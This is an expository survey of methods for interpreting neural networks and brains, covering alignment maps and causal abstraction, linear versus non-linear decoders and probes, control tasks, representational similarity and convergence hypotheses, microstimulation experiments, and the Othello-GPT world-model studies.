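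For the matching task, the study trained networks with three layers of 16 units, which were more than 99% accurate. Of the three algorithms tested, the first makes both comparisons before combining them, the second makes only the first comparison as a separate step, and the third copies the first object and does everything else in one step. The study compared maps that pick out groups of units, linear maps that rotate the activations, and non-linear maps, which were themselves reversible neural networks.

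The scores for the two comparison algorithms fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps, but were nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. A researcher who used only linear maps might have taken the drop as evidence about where in the network the comparisons are available.

The copying algorithm scored about 50%, no better than guessing, with every kind of map. The activations seemed to contain the necessary information, since Sutter and colleagues checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activations. But the non-linear map stayed below 55% even on the 1.28 million swaps used to train it. When trained on only 1,000 swaps, it scored over 99% on them, presumably by memorising them. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map was probably too small to fit such a complicated function.

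Their measurements suggest why the function was so complicated. Among the raw inputs, the closest two that agreed on both comparisons were about half as far apart as the closest two that did not. By the third layer, they were about 45 times closer together. The network had almost merged inputs that differed only in ways irrelevant to the answer, but the copying algorithm depends on those differences. So although almost any map may exist, how hard it is to learn depends partly on what the network does. With reversible networks, only the maps for the copying algorithm could not be learned, although Geiger and colleagues say this of the maps in general.

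Sutter and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random weights. The theorem does not apply to these networks because they do not solve the task, but the most powerful map still scored over 80% on the matching task.

The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models with published copies from many stages of training. In the test sentences, two people such as Juana and Kristi find something, and the sentence ends with "Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of all four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million weights. The two smallest models did not learn the task even after training. The largest began to learn it only around training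 step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage. The researchers repeated the experiment on five more training runs of this model and failed to find a good map for one run, which they suspect was because they had not tuned the map's training well enough.

**Networks trained to use a particular algorithm.** In another experiment, networks had to decide whether "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" was true, where P, Q and R are each a claim that two objects are equal. One algorithm works out "P and Q" and "Q and R", then combines them with "or". A second works out "P or R" and Q, then combines them with "and". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the first algorithm's variables in its second layer. In that layer, linear maps scored perfectly on the first algorithm but only about 75% on the second. In a network trained to use the second algorithm, linear maps scored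 perfectly on the second and about 65% on the first. With non-linear maps these differences almost vanished, so those maps could not identify which algorithm a network had been trained to use.

### Allowing only linear maps

These results are a good reason to allow only linear maps, though the last test was easy for such maps. Sutter and colleagues had trained each network to hold the variables in chosen units, so a rotation that leaves the units unchanged could locate the variables.

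The way networks compute gives another reason to use linear maps. Units respond to weighted sums of their inputs, so the next layer can respond immediately to anything that varies along a direction. Other information takes more processing, as in the earlier example of two units whose values differ for faces and are equal for houses. A linear map would miss the difference between faces and houses in that layer, arguably rightly, because the network has not yet computed it. A non-linear map could perform that computation before the network does, or perform one that the network never does.

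This requires assuming the linear representation hypothesis, which is that networks encode information in directions among their activations, or in flat spaces spanned by several directions. Geiger and colleagues list studies that used linear methods to find internal variables in tasks such as arithmetic, sentiment analysis and judging truth. But those studies assumed that any such variables would be linear. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) shows how common this assumption is. Principal component analysis (which finds the directions along which activations vary most), sparse autoencoders and the usual search for a rotation all produce linear features, so a researcher who uses only these tools will not find nonlinear ones.

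The clearest counterexample that Geiger and colleagues cite comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained such networks to repeat sequences and found that they stored each symbol's identity as a direction and its position as the size of the activation. Suppose the letter b adds 1 to the activation along its direction if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second. The possible totals are 0, 0.1, 1 and 1.1. The letter b is second when the total is 0.1 or 1.1 but not when it is 0 or 1, so no single cut-off separates the two cases.

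The evidence about language models is less clear. Sutter and colleagues write that there is strong evidence that some concepts are encoded non-linearly, while Geiger and colleagues know of no example of a non-linearly encoded causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Part of this disagreement is about what "linear" means. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. This counts as non-linear if each concept must have a single direction, but as linear under a broader definition, because the circle lies in a plane that can be found with a linear map.

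How a researcher describes the content can also affect whether its encoding appears linear. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues reported that a network trained on the board game Othello encoded the board non-linearly. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found a linear encoding in the same kind of network by testing whether each piece belonged to the player about to move instead of whether it was black or white. Testing only one description of the board may therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about its encoding.

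Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis because the scores of linear maps rose roughly in line with Pythia's performance during training, but they cannot formalise this intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task itself. Linearity also does not guarantee a single answer, since many different algorithms can fit the same small network.

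### Natural vehicles and independent content

One could instead require the parts of an algorithm to correspond to natural parts of the system. The theorem's coordinates would fail this test, since a code for the entire input is not a natural part of a layer. Geiger and colleagues object that this requirement would have to rest on something other than cause and effect, because even the strangest of these maps gives a researcher perfect control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But this control is rather easy to get. To make the network answer as the algorithm would after a swap, whoever builds the map first works out the answer, then picks activations that produce it. This works for any network that can produce all the answers.

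It is also hard to say which parts of a network are natural. Single units are the obvious candidates, because the function that replaces negative totals with zero acts on each unit separately. But if only they count, the network that Geiger and his colleagues trained on the matching task does not implement the circuit, even though the circuit predicts the network's behaviour after a simple rotation. Directions could also count as natural because later units respond to weighted sums, but that reason is based on cause and effect, and naturalness adds nothing to it.

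Other philosophers, including Shagrir and Michael Rescorla, argue that what a system computes depends on what its states represent. On this view, something in a network could play the role of B2 only if there were an independent reason to think that it represented whether the second pair was "same". This would rule out most of the strange maps, but many theories of content cannot supply the independent reason. Geiger and colleagues suggest that if the inputs represent faces and the output represents "yes" or "no", then B2 represents sameness of expression because of its place in the circuit. B2's content then depends on the algorithm, so it cannot be used to choose the algorithm.

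A theory like Shea's might avoid this circle by deriving content from training. But it would then imply that an accidental copy of a trained network computes nothing, even though it works in exactly the same way. Training also usually rewards only final answers. The training history therefore shows what an intermediate state is for only if we can explain how the state helped to produce those answers, which again requires some idea of the algorithm.

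Misrepresentation causes a related problem. Suppose a network fits the matching circuit except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as "same". We could say that the network misrepresents that pair, but another circuit with this exception built in fits the network perfectly and implies no mistake. Geiger and colleagues conclude that error may be possible only if we can prefer a simpler algorithm to a more accurate one. They suggest that simpler algorithms may better predict what a system will do next.

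### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

They also use prediction to answer the theorem. They accept that in a minimal sense a network may implement every algorithm for its task, but argue that not all of these implementations explain its behaviour. Suppose a child has solved the matching task with shapes and faces, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she uses the matching circuit, she should succeed with shapes and arrows too. A list of her answers to shapes and faces would not predict this. Geiger and colleagues cite a similar result for language models. Jing Huang and colleagues used linear maps to predict whether a model would succeed on unfamiliar versions of a task. One task was to judge whether a price lay between two numbers, and the new versions gave the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

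Sutter and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this requirement. They tested maps for trained and untrained versions of the largest Pythia model on names that had not appeared in the maps' training. None of the maps they tried worked for the untrained version, not even powerful non-linear ones. For the trained version, a non-linear map still scored perfectly and a linear map scored reasonably well.

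However, researchers still have to decide how new the test inputs must be. The maps for untrained models had already passed a test on new sentences, and failed only when the names were new as well. The small network at the start of this section raises the same problem. It matches the circuit perfectly when every input is 0 or 1, but it also accepts other numbers. If the first pair differs by 1 and the second by 0.001, both pairs are "different", so the circuit's answer is "match". The network's output is 0.999 − 0.99 × 1.001 ≈ 0.008, which means "no match". Whether this counts as a mistake depends on whether the task is meant to include such inputs.

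A test on new inputs also cannot rule out every map that runs the algorithm itself. A map that could recover the names from the activations and had the whole algorithm built in might handle unfamiliar names just as well. It therefore makes sense to limit how much a map can compute as well as test what it predicts. A rotation cannot contain such an algorithm, so the linear map's score on new names is better evidence about the trained model than the non-linear map's perfect score, although the linear map's score comes from one model and one task.

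## Decoding studies in brains and in networks

An alignment map has to translate activations into every variable of a proposed algorithm. Most studies of brains and networks use a map that predicts only one property, such as whether a picture shows a face. Neuroscientists call it a decoder, and people who study artificial networks usually call it a probe.

### How to train one

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) explain the method with an imaginary experiment on the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. A volunteer lies in a scanner and repeatedly views two striped patterns with different tilts. For each viewing, the scanner measures activity in many small blocks of tissue, called voxels. The researcher selects the voxels in the primary visual cortex and labels each recording with the pattern shown. Each recording is then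 a point in a space with one dimension per voxel, just as a layer's activations are a point in a space with one dimension per unit.

Training a linear decoder means finding a weight for each voxel so that the weighted sum falls above a cut-off for one pattern and below it for the other. The researcher finds the weights using some of the recordings and tests them on the rest, then repeats this with a different part held back each time. Testing on held-back recordings is essential because, with more voxels than recordings, a linear decoder can nearly always fit its training labels, even random ones. If the decoder does better than chance on the held-back recordings, the activity carries information about tilt.

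A probe works the same way. To look for parts of speech, a researcher runs sentences through a language model, saves one layer's activations for each word, labels the words as nouns, verbs and so on, and trains the probe to predict the labels from the activations.

In both cases the experimenter chooses the property to decode, who or what supplies the labels, and how powerful the decoder is. A decoder trained on faces and houses does not show whether "round outline" would have fitted just as well. The source of the labels matters for a property like "sounds friendly". A linear decoder can only add and subtract, whereas a decoder that is itself a neural network can do much more with the same activity. The experimenter does not choose how well the decoder scores on new recordings, and a decoder trained on an unrelated signal, such as the refrigerator's hum, would fail this test.

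### Object identity in the retina

Whether a decoder can detect faces from the retina's output depends on the decoder's power. Everything the brain learns about an object by sight passes through the retina, so the retina's output must carry the information that the object is a face. But if the face moves slightly or the light changes, the activity of many cells changes. No single set of weights on the cells' activity gives a high total for faces and a low total for everything else across all these conditions. Baker and colleagues use the retina as their example of useful information in an unusable format.

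A powerful enough non-linear decoder could still identify an object, such as a face, from the retina's output. But it would have to perform much of the processing that the visual cortex normally does, so its success would be poor evidence that the retina represents faces. Similarly, when non-linear alignment maps made an untrained network appear to run an algorithm, the maps themselves were doing the computation.

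Many neuroscientists therefore use only linear decoders. A single neuron could in principle compute a weighted sum of its inputs, so they assume that the next stage of the brain could also read whatever a linear decoder can. Some define a property as "explicitly represented" when a linear decoder can read it. This definition fits Level 2 of Baker and colleagues' scheme, which requires only that the information be usable.

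### Why decoding does not show use

Ritchie and his colleagues object to a common inference, which they call the decoder's dictum, that successful decoding gives strong evidence about what a pattern of brain activity represents. Its defenders assume that a linear decoder approximates how other parts of the brain use that activity. Ritchie and his colleagues accept that such a decoder is biologically plausible, but they point out that it can exploit any difference between two sets of recordings, including differences the brain doesn't use.

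Even when a brain area represents a property, a decoder may be using some other signal to read it. For example, neurons in the primary visual cortex that prefer the same tilt sit together in narrow columns. Decoders can read tilt from this area, even though a typical voxel is too coarse to pick out the columns. They may be exploiting uneven sampling of the columns, a large-scale bias in how the area is laid out, or responses to the edges of the striped patch the person is viewing.

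Decoding accuracy is a misleading guide to which brain areas respond most to motion. Most cells in area V5 respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex. But in a 2009 study cited by Ritchie and colleagues, motion was decoded with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and only 65% from V5. Failure to decode a feature is also weak evidence that an area does not represent it. In monkeys, single neurons in some face-selective patches of cortex distinguish strongly between individual faces, but researchers could not decode identity from scans of the same patches.

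A decoder can also recover information in a format that the brain does not use. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that decoded the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form. This works because each form can be calculated from the other, and the paper concludes that decoding does not reveal which scheme a brain uses.

Linking decoding to behaviour helps somewhat in showing that the brain uses the decoded information. In one experiment, volunteers judged shapes in a brain scanner. Researchers could decode a shape's category from the lateral occipital cortex when the volunteer answered correctly but not when the volunteer answered wrongly. Earlier visual areas did not show this difference, so perhaps only activity in the lateral occipital cortex guided the answers. Ritchie and colleagues still consider this insufficient, since a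 region's activity can correlate with the information that drives behaviour without driving behaviour itself. They prefer studies that predict behaviour from the arrangement of the activity, though they describe the results as a way forward and not as proof. For example, people categorise a picture faster when the brain activity it evokes lies further from the decoder's cut-off, as a standard psychological model of decisions predicts.

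The same argument applies to probes, but it is much easier to check in a network because the weights can be inspected. Suppose a probe separates faces from houses perfectly using A minus B. If every unit in the next layer gives A and B equal weights, and no other route leads out of the layer, the rest of the network responds only to their sum. The probe has then found real information that the network discards.

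### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy is due to the probe itself. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "walk" might always be tagged as an adjective. No linguistic rule predicts these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

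| Probe and activations | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo's first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with only 10 hidden units, first layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained layers on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The linear probe and the neural-network probe did equally well on real tags, but the second could memorise almost any tags it was given, so its high score is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. The first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second but lower selectivity, which is accuracy on real tags minus accuracy on randomly assigned ones. This may be because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer. Hewitt and Liang suggested thinking of probes as craftspeople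 rather than thermometers, because a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn as well as on the representation it is given.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task gives each word just one tag, which makes pure memorisation the best strategy, whereas real words like "love" can be nouns or verbs. It proposed keeping the real labels and comparing the activations with deliberately simplified ones. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise needs more bits, so researchers do not have to tune the probe's size by hand.

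*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a deeper problem with control tasks, which are based on the assumption that only the probe contributes to accuracy on random tags. The model contributes too, because a probe can memorise a tag for "walk" only if the activations make "walk" recognisable. The paper's method, which uses a trained prompt to make the language model itself produce the tags, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested that it was the most selective.

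No single method has replaced control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses them in their original form, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, still presents them as the baseline. According to the review, high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the property. This claim seems too strong, given that a probe on untrained layers reached a selectivity of 20.6.

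Other researchers now design the control around a shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Position therefore can't be the whole explanation, but this kind of control only tests for shortcuts that researchers have already thought of.

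### When a simple map counts as a world model

People often say that a network has a "world model", meaning that it tracks the situation its data came from and does not merely imitate the data. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn this into a condition that researchers can test. They use the example of a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. A person who looks at the living room can mark the robot's position on a floor plan. A researcher can also try to calculate the position from the activations of the network that controls the robot. The network contains a model of the robot's position if the two always agree:

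φ(w) = g(f(α(w)))

Here w is the state of the room, α is the process that turns it into a camera image, f is the part of the network up to the chosen layer, g is the map from activations to the floor plan, and φ is the person's direct description of the room. In practice a good approximation is enough.

Both g and φ must be simple, which for g usually means linear. If g could be any function, it might compute the position itself, as a powerful decoder does with the retina. If φ could be any function, a researcher could calculate anything from the activations and call it the feature of the room being modelled.

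Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple map gets the same answer from the raw input. For example, in 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes could read the locations of places from a language model's activations. But a linear map can already recover rough locations from statistics about which words occur together, so Li and colleagues want more evidence before calling this world model learned. A world model is "emergent" only if no simple map recovers it from the output, since a network trained to report the robot's position would have to contain that position somewhere. It is "causal" only if it helps determine what the network does, which usually takes an intervention to establish.

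For φ, "simple" often just means that people can understand the description, which Li and colleagues admit is vague. This criterion biases the definition towards world models that match human concepts. But the bias affects only which questions researchers ask. If they ask about the robot's position, they can still test whether a linear map predicts it in new situations.

### Comparing patterns of similarity

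Researchers can also compare two systems without choosing a property to decode, usually with representational similarity analysis. They show both systems the same pictures and calculate, within each system, how much the responses to each pair of pictures differ. They then compare the two lists of differences.

Suppose two units in one network take the values (1, 1) for a picture of a cat, (1, 2) for a dog and (5, 1) for a car. Two units in another network take the values (0, 3), (1, 3) and (0, 7) for the same three pictures. In both networks, the cat is 1 away from the dog and 4 away from the car, and the dog is about 4.1 away from the car. The method compares these distances, so it finds a perfect match without anyone having to pair up the units or know what they mean. For the same reason, it can compare a network with a brain, or a brain with people's own judgements of how similar the pictures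 are.

The experimenter still picks the pictures and the measure of difference. With only these three pictures, a match might reflect size, shape or whether the thing pictured is alive. Matching distances also do not determine what either system's states are about, as with the three evenly spaced points.

### Do different systems converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposed that as models become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even when one model is trained on images and another on text, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. If so, there would be more reason to think that the structure researchers find inside a network reflects the world rather than their own interpretation.

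Much of the evidence comes from comparing which items two models treat as neighbours. For each captioned photograph in a collection, a researcher lists the photographs that a vision model treats as most similar to it and the captions that a language model treats as most similar to its caption, then counts how many of the listed captions belong to the listed photographs. Other measures compare all the similarities at once.

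Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making networks deeper or wider can by itself raise these similarity scores. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of items, which removes any real agreement, and measured the scores that remained. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence on global measures vanished. Image and text models' representations still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the global agreement because it is applied to the best score over many layers. They consider global convergence an open question.

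A comparison with untrained models is more worrying. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Models with the same general design therefore start out alike and become less alike with training. The paper concludes that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data, not from a common model of reality. This goes a little too far, since trained models could be alike for a different reason from untrained ones. But because the similarity score is higher before training, a high score alone is not evidence of what the models have learned.

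Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, offer a different explanation of the agreement. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people cannot, but do not see red. Bosch and her colleagues propose that a system represents whatever its senses, goals and resources make worth representing, so two systems agree where these overlap. On this view, today's networks resemble human brains because people took the training photographs, named the objects in them and designed the architectures. A network trained to recognise dog breeds picks up different features from one trained to find tumours, but this does not make either network's model of reality worse than the other's.

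Bosch and colleagues point out that differences between systems are often systematic. For example, image classifiers rely on texture where people rely on shape. If every system were approaching one ideal, they argue, the differences should look like random error. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because the original hypothesis is about systems with ever more data and capacity, and a bee has little of either. Bosch and colleagues reply that a bigger brain and more data would not give a bee human representations, but nobody has tested this. They recommend training networks on data that is much less like human experience, such as the echoes a bat hears, to see where the agreement stops.

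*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that models trained separately on different kinds of data end up with the same representation, up to a rotation, if the data come from one world and the training pairs link the same states of that world. This is a strong assumption about what the data share. A rotation leaves all the distances unchanged but mixes the units, so even perfect agreement of this kind would not show whether the vehicle is A, B or A minus B.

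Today's systems may agree because they were trained on similar data, so their agreement does not show that they have found the one correct description of reality. But shared data would not make their representations observer-dependent in Searle's sense, which requires an observer to decide what the states mean. People who choose the training photographs help to cause a network's internal structure, but that structure is then the same whoever examines it. A very flexible measure of similarity leaves an observer more room for interpretation, because it can find agreement between systems that work quite differently. A strict measure leaves much less, particularly if untrained networks fail it.

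### Reading digits from the weights alone

Perhaps a network's structure could be distinctive enough to show what its states represent, without anyone supplying the meanings. Lässig (2025) tested this idea in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, motivated by a theory of consciousness. A string of bits can be read as a picture or as music, but on some theories a brain state that is an experience of a red square could not equally well be an experience of a green triangle. He therefore measures ambiguity as the uncertainty, in bits, about what a state represents once its structure is known.

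Lässig trained thousands of small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each network has ten output units, one per digit, and each unit has 50 incoming weights. He shuffled the ten units and tried to work out which digit each one stood for without showing the network any images. He first calculated how similar every pair of units was by comparing the directions of their weights. Units for digits that look alike might have similar weights, for example. He then compared these similarities with a reference pattern, trying all 3,628,800 possible orders of the ten units and keeping the best match.

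He identified every unit correctly in networks trained with dropout, a method that randomly switches off some units during training. He got 38% right in networks with ordinary training and 12% in untrained networks. Guessing would get 10% right. The two kinds of trained network recognised digits almost equally well, so a network's performance does not reveal how distinctive its structure is. The method also worked well when the reference and test networks had hidden layers of different sizes. With only two output units, it did no better than guessing, because the similarity between two units is the same in either order.

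A second experiment shuffled the 784 input units, one for each pixel, and trained a decoder to estimate how far each pixel lay from the centre of the image. The decoder accounted for 84% of the variation in this distance in networks with ordinary training, 70% in networks with dropout, and none in untrained networks. Distance from the centre is only part of a pixel's position, because it does not distinguish left from right or top from bottom.

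Lässig's method still depended on labels. He built the reference pattern by averaging five networks whose output units he had already matched to digits. If he had swapped the names "3" and "8" in those five networks, his method would have swapped them in every test network and still achieved the same perfect score. His second decoder likewise learned from hundreds of networks with known pixel positions. Similarly, someone with an unlabelled street plan can identify every street by its shape, but only by comparing it with a labelled plan of the same city.

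Lässig anticipates this objection and replies that his methods discover a structure in the networks, whereas a file is a picture by convention. He is right that the structure is there, since no choice of labels would have made the untrained networks match. He also acknowledges that he measured ambiguity only when the context was known, including the type of network, the dataset and the question being asked. He hopes that a decoder trained on many kinds of network could infer this context too. In 99.8% of cases, he found, a classifier could tell from a dropout network's weights whether it had learned digits or items of clothing, but that classifier also learned from labelled examples.

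The perfect score comes from only ten test networks, all trained on one simple task with the same ten categories. Lässig also studied weights, which stay fixed after training, rather than activations, which change with each input. Within those limits, the experiment shows that once someone has fixed the meanings in a few networks, the structure of another network can leave only one good way to assign those meanings to its parts.

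## Experiments that change internal states

A probe can find information in a layer even when the rest of the network discards that information. To find out whether a system uses a state, a researcher has to change the state and watch what the system does next. This is a harder test of the claim that a state means "face", because the claim must fit both the pictures that cause the state and the behaviour that follows when an experimenter produces the state with no face in view.

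Some neurons pass the first half of this test but fail the second. In *Playing the electric light orchestra* (2015), Cicmil and Krug review experiments that pass small currents into the visual cortex. In one of these, Uka and DeAngelis stimulated V5, where most cells respond to the direction of motion. Cells there also respond to depth, and some are sensitive enough to account for how well monkeys judge small differences in depth. The stimulation changed the monkeys' judgements of large differences in depth but not of small ones. A decoder trained on the most sensitive cells might well have detected both large and small differences.

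### Shifting what monkeys report

William Newsome's group made V5 (also called MT) the standard example of a successful intervention, beginning with *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction* (Salzman, Britten and Newsome, 1990). Neighbouring neurons in V5 tend to prefer the same direction of motion, firing faster when something moves that way and slower when it moves the opposite way. The researchers lowered an electrode into such a cluster in a monkey's brain, found its preferred direction, and showed the monkey a patch of dots in the part of the visual field the cluster responds to. On each trial, some of the dots moved in the preferred direction or the opposite one, and the rest appeared at random. The monkey reported the overall direction by looking towards one of two targets. On a random half of the trials, the researchers stimulated the cluster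 with a current of 10 microamperes while the dots were on the screen.

The current made the monkeys report the preferred direction more often, whether the dots were hard or easy to judge. *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* reports the size of such an effect in a later experiment in the same area, in which monkeys judged a cylinder while a depth cue varied. Stimulation shifted one monkey's judgements by about two thirds of its threshold, roughly the change in the display it needed to judge reliably.

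Moving the electrode by about a tenth of a millimetre removed the original effect, so the direction of the shift depended on which neurons the current reached. Raising the current to 80 microamperes also removed the bias and made the monkeys worse at the task. The monkeys had not learned to follow the current for a reward, because they got a drink only for correctly reporting how the dots had moved. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) concluded that under these conditions the animals' judgements rely heavily on direction-selective neurons in this area.

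In 1998 Andrew Parker and Newsome set out seven criteria for linking neurons to a perception, only two of which involve intervening on the neurons. Researchers should measure the neurons and the animal's judgements in comparable ways. The neurons should carry the relevant information during the task, reliably enough to account for the animal's accuracy. Across repeats of the same display, chance variations in firing should predict the animal's reports. Interfering with the neurons should change the reports, and removing some of them should make the animal worse at the task, at least temporarily. Finally, the firing should not depend on how the animal gives its answer.

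Neurons that meet that last criterion cannot simply mean "look left", but their firing can still be interpreted in more than one way. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) found that stimulating this area changes how long monkeys take to decide as well as what they choose. They suggest that the brain adds up the difference in firing between neurons with opposite preferences until the total reaches a set level. A burst of firing could therefore mean "upward motion" or "a point in favour of answering up", which always go together in this task. One could try to separate them by asking the monkey about something else, such as the colour of the dots, and checking whether the current still affects its answer.

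People can describe what stimulation is like, which sometimes helps researchers name what a site represents. Cicmil and Krug report that one patient saw a "blue, purple colour" when surgeons stimulated a site that turned out to respond most strongly to blue-purple. The results for faces are less consistent. In one study, stimulation caused face-related hallucinations or disrupted the naming of familiar faces at two thirds of face-selective sites. In another, stimulating the fusiform face area produced a simple spot of light or nothing.

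### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Othello is a game for two players, black and white, on a board of 64 squares. A legal move traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs all over the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on this game. Its vocabulary had 60 items, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Each of its eight layers had 512 activations per move. The main training set was 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares, such as "A4, E6, B3". It didn't include the board, the disc colours or the rules. After training, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal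 in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that excluded all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. On ordinary test games, which included that opening, the copy's top prediction was illegal in only 0.02% of cases.

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of the squares, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong about only 1.7% in the best layer, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. This difference suggests that these probes were not computing the board state entirely by themselves, though, as with the non-linear alignment maps, they might have computed part of it.

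In each test, the researchers took an unfinished game, chose one square and adjusted the network's activations in small steps until the probe decoded a different state for that square. In a worked example, the layer after the edit restored the original disc, presumably by recalculating it from the list of moves, so they repeated the edit in each later layer. If the network uses the board, it should predict moves that are legal on the altered board, even if they would be illegal in the real game.

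Li and colleagues compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N most probable moves, counting both the illegal moves among its predictions and the legal moves missing from them. Against the altered board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. Each wrong move counts twice, once as an illegal inclusion and once as a legal omission, so 0.12 amounts to one wrong move in about 17 games. For positions that no legal sequence of moves can reach, where the network could not have memorised what to do, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

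The edits also showed which squares matter for a given move. In the network trained on random games, changing a square usually affected the probability of the predicted move only if that square helped make the move legal. If the internal state merely correlated with the board, editing it would be unlikely to produce effects that match the rules of Othello so closely.

### Black and white, mine and yours

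A linear probe can read the board from the network if each disc is labelled "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used these labels on the same network, and a linear probe got 99.6% of squares right in the best layer, compared with 75% for a linear probe with the labels Li and colleagues had used. Li and colleagues' linear probes failed because of those labels, which led them to infer that the network encodes the board non-linearly.

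The labels could matter so much because a disc's colour is the product of two numbers. The first is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and the second is +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. Their product is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. A non-linear probe can compute this product, but a weighted sum cannot, just as it could not separate the faces from the houses when two units had different values for faces and equal values for houses. A linear probe can therefore detect empty squares but can do no better than chance on the colour of the discs. About 53% of squares are empty over the course of a game, so its accuracy would be roughly 53 + 47/2 ≈ 76%, close to the score that Nanda and colleagues report.

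Their edits were also simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added a single vector to the activations in each layer. This reduced the average error from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the original method. Adding the "empty" vector erased a disc, with an average error of 0.02.

The two methods were almost equally good at changing the predicted moves, so the edits did not by themselves show which labels were better. On black's turn, changing a disc from white to black is the same as changing it from "yours" to "mine". The labels differ when the same vector is used on both players' turns, because it makes a disc black on one turn and white on the next, but "mine" on both. The network also has components that attend only to one player's moves, every second item in the list, which fits the newer labels. Black and white seemed natural to Li and colleagues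 because a person looking at a board sees colours, but the network gets only a list in which the players alternate, and the same rules apply to both.

Nanda and colleagues suggest more generally that what counts as a natural feature may be "in the eye of the beholder". Suppose that a network calculates gravity and one of its units holds the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a non-linear encoding of distance, or a linear encoding of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law. The choice of description seems to depend on the observer, but the quantity the network uses seems to do so less. If the next step divides by the unit's value, it uses squared distance, regardless of which quantity the researcher was looking for.

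### What the network uses besides the board

Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board, so the network does not always work out the board first. Most squares are full by then and the empty ones are increasingly likely to be legal, so a shortcut may be enough. The pattern remained when they required only 90% of the board to be correct. Yet editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still reduced the average error from 1.99 to 0.11. They suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves, or that it starts with a rough method and refines the result in later layers.

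They also unexpectedly found a direction for discs that have just changed colour. Subtracting it from the activations reduced the error from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network's predictions depend on this direction too. In their 2025 paper on world models, Li and colleagues accept that the Othello network also relies on "a variety of brittle heuristics", and that its world model explains only part of what it does.

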